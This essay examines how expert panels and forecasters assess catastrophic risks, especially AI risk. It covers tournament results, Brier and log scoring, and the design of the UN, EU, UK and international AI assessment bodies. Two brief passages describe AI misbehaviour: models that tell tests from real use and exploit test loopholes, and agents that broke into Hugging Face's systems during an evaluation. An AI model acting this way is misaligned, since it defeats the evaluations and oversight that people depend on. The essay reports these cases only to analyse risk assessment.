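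The correlations between participants' scores on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. Short-run skill may not carry over to distant catastrophes. It is also possible that 38 questions were too few, and the participants too alike in accuracy, to reveal a real connection. More questions resolve in 2030.

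### Too low on AI, too high on most disasters

Both groups forecast AI progress poorly. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
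| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because a forecaster who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four, so the true combined ratio is somewhere between about 3 and 65. The experts deserve only limited credit, since they too thought each result less likely than not.

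Neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate on every question. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

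AI has since far surpassed those benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked many such forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. That same month OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters still gave only a 5 percent chance that it would happen that year, according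 to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

Todd says his own misses came from often forecasting something halfway between the recent, faster trend in AI and the older, slower one, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the speed-up would last. The faster trend continued. He also points out that forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. They underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effects on society, so these misses are not direct evidence that they underestimate its dangers.

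Many of the commissions erred in the other direction. The Spaceguard panel put the number of large asteroids at twice the true figure, the 2009 influenza scenario had about five times too many deaths, and most of Lugar's experts expected too many new nuclear states. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises experiments in which people overestimated rare events, underestimated very likely ones and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. This habit could produce both kinds of error, because a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities will overestimate the chance of a very rare disaster and underestimate the chance that a technology will keep improving quickly when that is almost certain. It can't be the whole explanation, since several of the commissions' errors were about severity rather than probability, and the economic cost of Covid-19 was higher than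 the panels had warned.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, who had asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their probabilities add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and apparently one took place. That looks like an overestimate by a factor of almost three, but it is weak evidence, because if the experts were right and the attacks were independent, there was still a 24 percent chance of seeing one attack or none.

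### How scores treat a small probability

The usual measure in these contests is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains, a perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

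Suppose one panel gives a disaster a 0.1 percent chance this year, another gives 1 percent, and the disaster doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.001² = 0.000001 and 0.01² = 0.0001. Their logarithmic scores are −ln(0.999) = 0.001 and −ln(0.99) = 0.010.

| Forecast | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Logarithmic, no disaster | Logarithmic, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
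| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.30 |

The panels disagree by a factor of ten about the danger, but their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the panel that says 1 percent scores worse by an average of 0.000081 points per question, the same penalty as for saying that a fair coin has a 50.9 percent chance of landing heads. A forecaster competing on Brier score therefore has almost no reason to work out whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

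The logarithmic score separates the two panels more clearly, especially when the disaster happens, and it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who is certain and wrong. The four specialists in Lugar's survey who put a nuclear attack at 100 percent would have received that score. But the logarithmic score doesn't make up for the shortage of events. The difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a hundred questions on which no disaster happens favour the 0.1 percent panel by only about 2.5 to 1.

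*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and his colleagues by practitioners in risk and insurance, questions whether more accurate probabilities help anyone facing a possible catastrophe, because the damage depends on how large the event is. It adds that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable in the crash of 2008. Its warning about track records is sound, since a long run of quiet years rewards people who ignore rare losses. The paper is less convincing as a case against estimating probabilities, because governments still have to decide how much to spend on each danger.

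### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to score experts before anyone relies on their answers. The analyst mixes the real questions with test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the truth should have a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value it should have an even chance of falling below, and a high value it should have a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

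Over 20 test questions, about two true answers should fall outside an expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is far too sure, because accurate ranges would miss that many only about once in 2,400 attempts. Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind, calculated over all four intervals marked out by the three values. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight in the combined answer is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

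Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from most of the test questions in each study and checked the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting the experts by performance gave better forecasts than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. An earlier check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found a much smaller advantage. In the 2017 study, the performance-weighted forecasts did better mainly because their ranges were narrower, and they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

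Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions is difficult for rare disasters because it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. The method suits claims about severity best. The EMP Commission could have asked its members at what voltage a given relay would fail, tested the relay, and weighted their other judgements by the accuracy of their answers. The specialists who guessed poorly in the Pentagon programme of the 1990s would probably have received little weight. There is no similar test for the chance that a hostile state will launch a missile. The tournament's results also suggest that weighting would make little difference to century-long probabilities, since accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about 2100.

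### Asking for very small numbers

The wording of a question can change the answer more than any weighting. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The odds version also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so the format may not be the only cause. An employee of the institute wrote in a comment on the announcement of the results that its staff were surprised by the size of the effect but thought it would be smaller among experts with settled views and superforecasters used to thinking in probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still shift those groups' estimates a thousandfold. Karger said in his interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

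One remedy researchers suggest is to ask for odds and anchor them to events whose frequency anyone can look up, such as death by lightning. Another is to break a disaster into steps, as Neustadt and Fineberg did with the spread and deadliness of the 1976 virus. This helps only if the estimate for each step is sound, and people who avoid the ends of the probability scale will overestimate the chances of unlikely steps and underestimate those of likely ones.

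Statisticians can also correct the forecasts afterwards. A common formula raises the odds to a power greater than one, which moves underconfident forecasts closer to 0 or 1. With a power of 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent, and analysts can check that change against hundreds of resolved questions. The same formula turns 1 percent into about 1 in 9,800. Nobody has enough resolved questions about events that rare to check whether a hundredfold cut is right.

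The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which can at least be scored immediately. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was, which suggests poor judgement about people. It does not prove poor judgement about AI, and a lone expert who sees a danger early may know that nobody agrees.

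The method can also confuse readers. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the first report of the institute's AI panel presented forecasts of other panellists' answers as if they were forecasts of the event itself. The institute corrected the report after criticism of how one question was framed.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

This panel is the institute's largest continuing experiment, a three-year series of monthly surveys that began in 2025. Its members are AI scientists, economists, people who work in the industry and superforecasters, and the institute asks a sample of the public the same questions. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September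 2026.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts under two assumptions about how fast AI improves by 2030. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall figures and compares them with forecasts that four leading AI models made in September.

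| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI improves slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI improves rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 are three times as pessimistic as the experts' and range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test, which is a reason to take the models' figures seriously. But that test consists of ordinary questions that resolve soon, so, like the superforecasters' own record, it leaves doubt about forecasts of rare events.

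The panel's experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10 percent, half the figure from the 2022 experts. The lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the two groups had different members and the 2022 group drew heavily on one movement. Panellists who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimates of AI's effect on society, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

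The experts' forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The panel has also made a forecast about harm that can be checked much sooner. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a roughly one in three chance by then. Unlike the WMD commission, the institute set a minimum level of harm.

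A rough comparison of one expected harm and one expected benefit of rapid AI progress depends heavily on small probabilities. In the experts' forecasts, rapid progress raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from 1 to 5 percent. If a catastrophe kills at least 820 million people, the extra 4 points amount to some 1.3 million expected deaths a year over about 24 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the next survey, the experts expected rapid progress to prevent about 1.15 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The two figures are about equal, though the comparison leaves out every other benefit and harm. If the extra risk were 0.4 points instead of 4, the expected deaths from catastrophe would fall to about 130,000 a year.

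## What the record implies for bodies that assess AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give probabilities and dates for AI disasters, but no government appointed them. Governments have set up bodies to assess AI risk, nearly all since late 2023, and these seldom publish probabilities or dates.

### The bodies and their rules

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair an international report on the subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of this *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, but the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lets the chair decide the scope, choose the writers and settle the wording. An adviser who still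 disagrees with a near-final draft can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report is not allowed to recommend policies.

The UN General Assembly created its own AI panel in August 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, and that the American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund support it with money or in kind. The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) within about three months of its first meeting. Its members affirmed a "broad consensus", though none had to endorse every point. The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military AI, so the report leaves out chemical and biological misuse wherever that touches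 on the military.

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to help enforce the EU's AI Act, and it pays them for tasks it requests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules than either international body has. During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. A simple majority of members can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a risk, and the office must process it within two weeks. The regulation doesn't provide for minority opinions, so members outvoted 31–29 would have no guaranteed way to explain their dissent.

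Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models itself. It is a directorate of a government department, which funds it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

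The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has also tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the same department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None was law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

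The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, was the closest AI equivalent of the older commissions. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report of March 2021, it warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It urged Congress to double spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

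| Body | Who appoints and pays | Members' interests | Probabilities and dates | Dissent | Checks on past claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who picks the writers; Britain helps to run the secretariat | Employers listed | Some, borrowed from outside forecasters | Footnote or appendix | A short passage of updates |
| UN panel | The General Assembly appoints; three governments and a private fund contribute | No individual declarations in its first report | Future stages without years or odds | Not attributed to members | First full report due in 2027 |
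| EU panel | The European Commission does both | Published declarations; no current ties to AI providers | Not required | No provision | Not required |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government department does both | Company partnerships announced | Measured trends with dates | Staff publish as one institution | Trend estimates revised in public |

The bodies are less separate than they appear in the table. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is on the European Commission's list of its 60 experts. At least ten people on that list, including the EU panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Two of the report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel. AISI and Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, share the report's secretariat.

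Some overlap among bodies that assess AI risk is unavoidable because the field is small, so their agreement does not amount to several independent findings. Similarly, Mike McConnell's warning about terrorism added little to the WMD commission's if both came from the same estimate.

### Which of the older tests work for AI

Laboratory tests settled more about electromagnetic pulse than decades of argument had, and AI is easier to test than a power grid. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50 percent of the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, which means growing 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth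 in a year. Two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Because the institute published its estimates with dates, anyone can see how wrong they were.

Tests before release also produce a list of faults found in time, which defenders of the year-2000 repairs could only partly supply. If companies recorded which of the vulnerabilities found by AISI they then fixed, there would be evidence for the prevention objection.

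Unlike a protective relay, an AI model may behave differently because it is in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. A poor test score therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

Capability tests also share the main limitation of the EMP Commission's method, since they show what could happen but not how likely it is. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The EMP commissioners similarly included any capability that prudent officials could not exclude. Being unable to rule out a threat is a good reason to add a safeguard, but it is not an estimate of the chance of an attack.

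Counting incidents would help in estimating likelihood. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and act with little human help) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. Few of the older commissions made this distinction as carefully.

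One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, however, and a useful count would have to be compared with the amount of work that agents do. If incidents double in a year while that work quadruples, the rate per task has halved, even though the total harm may have doubled. Companies also have little reason to report their own failures, as the Senate's Y2K investigators found.

For epidemics, researchers fitted a curve to hundreds of events and extended it to the largest ones. Doing the same for AI would require years of counts of events sorted by size of harm, but AI systems change so fast that pooling the years would mix different hazards.

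Dated forecasts of AI progress are already possible. Bengio and colleagues included one from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55 percent of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. By September 2026 AI had scored 94 percent on the benchmark. Bengio and colleagues also reported that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. A model reached 3.1 hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out. At the reported pace, that increase would have taken about 18 months, although the half-hour figure was probably some months old when the report was published. Both estimates were too low, which readers can tell only because the estimates included numbers and dates.

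Comparing countries was very useful for Y2K but works for only some AI risks. The UN panel puts 75 percent of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 percent in China. Too few countries build the most advanced systems for researchers to compare careful builders with careless ones, and an agent that escaped control in one country could cause damage in another, whatever precautions the second had taken. AI use varies much more, from over half the population in some countries to probably under 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so researchers could compare rates of fraud or job loss. Income and age would distort the results, as they distorted comparisons of pandemic preparedness.

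### A hazard that changes while the panel sits

Astronomers were able to halve their estimate of the number of large asteroids because the asteroid population stayed the same while they counted it. AI changes faster than researchers can narrow their uncertainty about it. The two scientific panels call this an "evidence dilemma", because officials who act early may choose useless measures and those who wait may act too late.

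The historical record is of little use for estimating AI risk. Three pandemics in a century gave a yearly chance of about 3 percent, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a similar rate. Even if the yearly risk were 53 percent, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be about one in twenty. The four years since the release of ChatGPT count strongly only against yearly risks above 53 percent, and no serious estimate is that high. Those years are even weaker evidence about the risk from AI systems in 2030.

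The companies under assessment also hold much of the evidence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own products but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. They are right that the panel should have explained how it corrected for this reliance. But some of the figures they object to, such as the doubling time for software tasks, come from outside organisations, and no comparable body of evidence is entirely independent of the companies.

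The EU panel has the best legal route to the data, though it is narrow. A member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel (20 people) to ask for a company's information. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and if so, the Commission sends it. Normally, only the leading member and two contributors may see the answer. The other 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it.

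### Odds, harm and scenarios

The UN panel wrote in its preliminary report that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This statement would be true whether the chance were one in ten or one in a million, and whether a thousand people died or a billion.

To separate probability from severity, an assessment body would define several levels of harm and estimate the probability of each. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts in effect did this when they gave one probability for an AI event that kills at least 50 people and a much smaller one for an event that kills over a tenth of humanity. A minister with both figures could not easily repeat the mistake in the 2018 British pandemic briefing, which paired the probability of any pandemic with the death toll of the worst one.

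This format suits sudden disasters better than slow harms. Bengio and colleagues also cover the effects of AI on jobs and on people's autonomy, which may worsen for years without any single event to forecast. For those, a panel would do better to forecast the value of a specific measure, such as employment among young programmers, on a given date.

The International AI Safety Report handles scenarios better than the influenza planners did, but it stops one step short. It includes four scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, developed:

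- progress stalls after 2025, and AI needs a lot of human help;
- progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant;
- progress continues, and AI does professional tasks that take people a month;
- progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at mental work.

The OECD called all four scenarios plausible but did not assign them probabilities. The scenarios run from stagnation to superhuman ability, so almost any outcome will fall within that range.

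Events in 2026 have already ruled out the first scenario. Suppose the OECD had given each scenario a 25 percent chance, and a rival forecaster had given the first only 5 percent. The likelihood ratio would now favour the rival by 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. Without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate even this small difference.

In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study of the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two. AI forecasting experts put it at 20 percent and superforecasters at 8 percent. That outcome is close to the fourth scenario, and the chapter could have included these estimates beside it.

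The UN panel describes the future more vaguely, sorting developments into short, medium and long term without giving years. Its medium term includes "established governance frameworks", which seems more like a hope than a forecast.

The main argument against adding odds is that experts who agree on a list of scenarios may disagree sharply about how likely each one is, and an average would hide this. A panel can show the disagreement by publishing the range of its members' estimates. Labelling scenarios without giving odds is easier, but news reports had dropped the label on the 2009 influenza scenario within four months.

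### Claims that somebody else marks

A body that made 25 dated forecasts a year would have 100 after four years, which is roughly enough to reveal serious overconfidence. The forecasts could cover capability test results, reported incidents, and whether companies keep their commitments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so there are many commitments to check.

Bengio and colleagues looked back at the 2025 edition and wrote that developments since then had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" it had described. This is probably true, but the project was judging its own forecast and did not list the claims it was checking. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, so nobody on the project has to revisit what the 2025 edition said about them.

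People who choose the questions they are scored on can pick easy ones, so outsiders should write some of the questions and mark all the answers.

Good scores on short-term questions may also lead readers to trust a body's long-term forecasts too much. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions gave no indication of whose estimates for 2100 to trust. Short-term scores are still useful because readers have reason to discount a body's forecasts for the next twenty years if it is consistently wrong about the next two.

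### Who should sit on a panel

The National Security Commission on AI included company executives, but the EU keeps company employees off its panel. The EU's separate Advisory Forum has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's arrangement is close to what Barbara Mintzes proposed for experts with ties to drug companies.

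A panel that excludes company staff loses some expertise, because few outsiders know how the most advanced systems work. The EU's rule reduces this loss by applying only during a member's term, so former employees can join. They may still have friends at their old companies or own shares in them, which is why the published declarations matter.

Exclusion also does not address members' opinions. Bengio has publicly warned about catastrophic AI risk for years and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, is co-president of LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI. This does not disqualify him, but he would find it awkward to report that the danger was smaller than he had thought, as the EMP commissioners would have after 17 years. Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of its prominent members. They do not doubt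 the members' integrity, but they reasonably ask for an explanation of how the panel chose its topics.

Tucker and colleagues also want individual declarations of interest, and describe how other bodies handle them. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses advisers' interests before meetings, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects confidential forms that a committee reviews. They disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editors of the website that published the article added that the site has received money from the Omidyar Network.

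Governments have interests too. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and founded the panel without a process for setting its rules. Its independence rests largely on its members' promise not to take instructions.

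Judging by older panels, it is best to exclude people whom AI companies pay, include people who disagree about the danger, and publish each member's estimate. Members will probably not persuade one another, since months of debate in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. Their disagreement is still useful to a government, but a consensus text would hide it. Attaching names may make members' estimates bolder or more timid, so a panel could publish them anonymously.

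### Assessment, advocacy and budgets

The UN panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. In the press release issued with its report on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay", and Maria Ressa, a journalist and the panel's other co-chair, wrote that the risks "to our species" were "too high" (United Nations, 2026). At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

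Guterres is a politician and is free to urge what he likes. Ressa's remark is a bigger problem because she is a co-chair, and readers will reasonably take her words as the panel's. Calling a risk too high requires some idea of its probability and of what people would give up to reduce it, and the panel had published no such judgement. The EMP Commission likewise called a risk "not acceptable" without estimating it.

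The UK institute has a similar conflict between roles. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Ministers benefit from hearing test results from someone who understands them, but a tester who also advises on policy may find it harder to report that the policy is unnecessary.

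The conflict of interest is worse when a commission also requests funding. In the same report, the National Security Commission on AI assessed America's position and asked for billions of dollars for a field in which several members' employers were selling products. This does not show that the amount was too high.

People who study a danger often know best how to reduce it, which is an argument for having the same panel assess a risk and recommend a response. The Spaceguard astronomers assessed the asteroid risk and proposed a search that astronomers like them would run, and it succeeded. An assessment with no recommendation is also easy to ignore. A panel could meet both concerns by publishing its estimate first and leaving a different group to propose a response and estimate its cost a few months later.

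The EU has partly separated risk assessment from decisions, since its scientific panel can raise an alert but the AI Office decides how to respond. The regulator in the American proposals would both evaluate models and decide whether to block them. It would be reluctant to find a model dangerous a year after approving it, so an outside panel ought to check its evaluations.

### Replication and re-assessment

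Independent researchers could repeat an AI test much more cheaply than engineers can destroy large power transformers. Non-profits in several countries already use the AISI's evaluation tools. But developers change and withdraw models, so a second team needs access to the same version as the first. Publishing the questions from a test of biological knowledge could help an attacker. The questions might also end up in later models' training data and spoil the test.

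Governments could instead pay a second laboratory to repeat the most important tests in confidence and publish whether its results agree. Outsiders still cannot settle the dispute over EPRI's relay tests, which shows why this is worth paying for.

All the bodies now revise their work often. The International AI Safety Report publishes short updates between editions, including one in November 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The UN panel has followed its preliminary report with a brief on the Hugging Face breach and, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, another on what countries need to benefit from AI. Mila reports that its next annual report will be ready for a meeting of governments in May 2027. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that working groups report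 every six months, which suits the pace of change in AI better than a diplomatic calendar does.

Frequent revision can also hide errors, because nobody has to admit that a forecast was wrong if a new edition replaces it before its date arrives. Each edition should therefore reprint the earlier forecasts with their outcomes.

Some reviews should start in response to events instead of on a fixed date. The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models. In 2009, American influenza advisers urged the government to name in advance the signs that should change its plans. For AI, one such sign might be a model that completes tasks twice as long as the published trend predicts.

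### Objections to asking for numbers

Numerical estimates of risk can mislead. A change of format can enormously shift the public's estimates of a tiny risk, and nobody knows how much it affects expert panels. People would also give an official figure more weight than one from a research institute, even if journalists left out the conditions attached to it.

But words can mislead too. In 1976, the lack of a number made it easier for officials to turn a guess about a flu pandemic into a certainty. Tucker and colleagues recommend standard phrases for confidence and uncertainty, like those climate scientists use. These would help if each phrase stood for a stated range of probabilities.

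A more serious objection is that experts have underestimated AI progress. The forecasts that Bengio and colleagues borrowed were too low, and so were the UK institute's estimates of hacking ability. If a panel bases its risk estimates on such forecasts, publishing those estimates could falsely reassure governments, and scores based on the previous generation of AI would not reveal the mistake in time.

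AI capability has exceeded forecasts since 2022, but older panels tended to overestimate disasters, so a panel should score its forecasts of capability and harm separately rather than raise every estimate. If capability keeps exceeding the forecasts, the panel can raise the top of its capability range without assuming that harm will increase at the same rate.

The last objection is that a panel may warn too late if it waits until it is calibrated. This is true of catastrophes, because calibration would take centuries. But a government does not need an exact probability to act. A precaution is worth taking if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of the disaster, multiplied by the damage and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

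Suppose a programme of testing and monitoring costs $10 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster as expensive as Covid-19, which cost about $14 trillion. The programme pays for itself if that chance is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 14,000), or about 1 in 700 a year. A panel whose members disagree over whether the risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 300 can therefore recommend the programme without settling their disagreement. If the programme cost $100 billion a year, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 70, and the recommendation would depend on which estimate was right.
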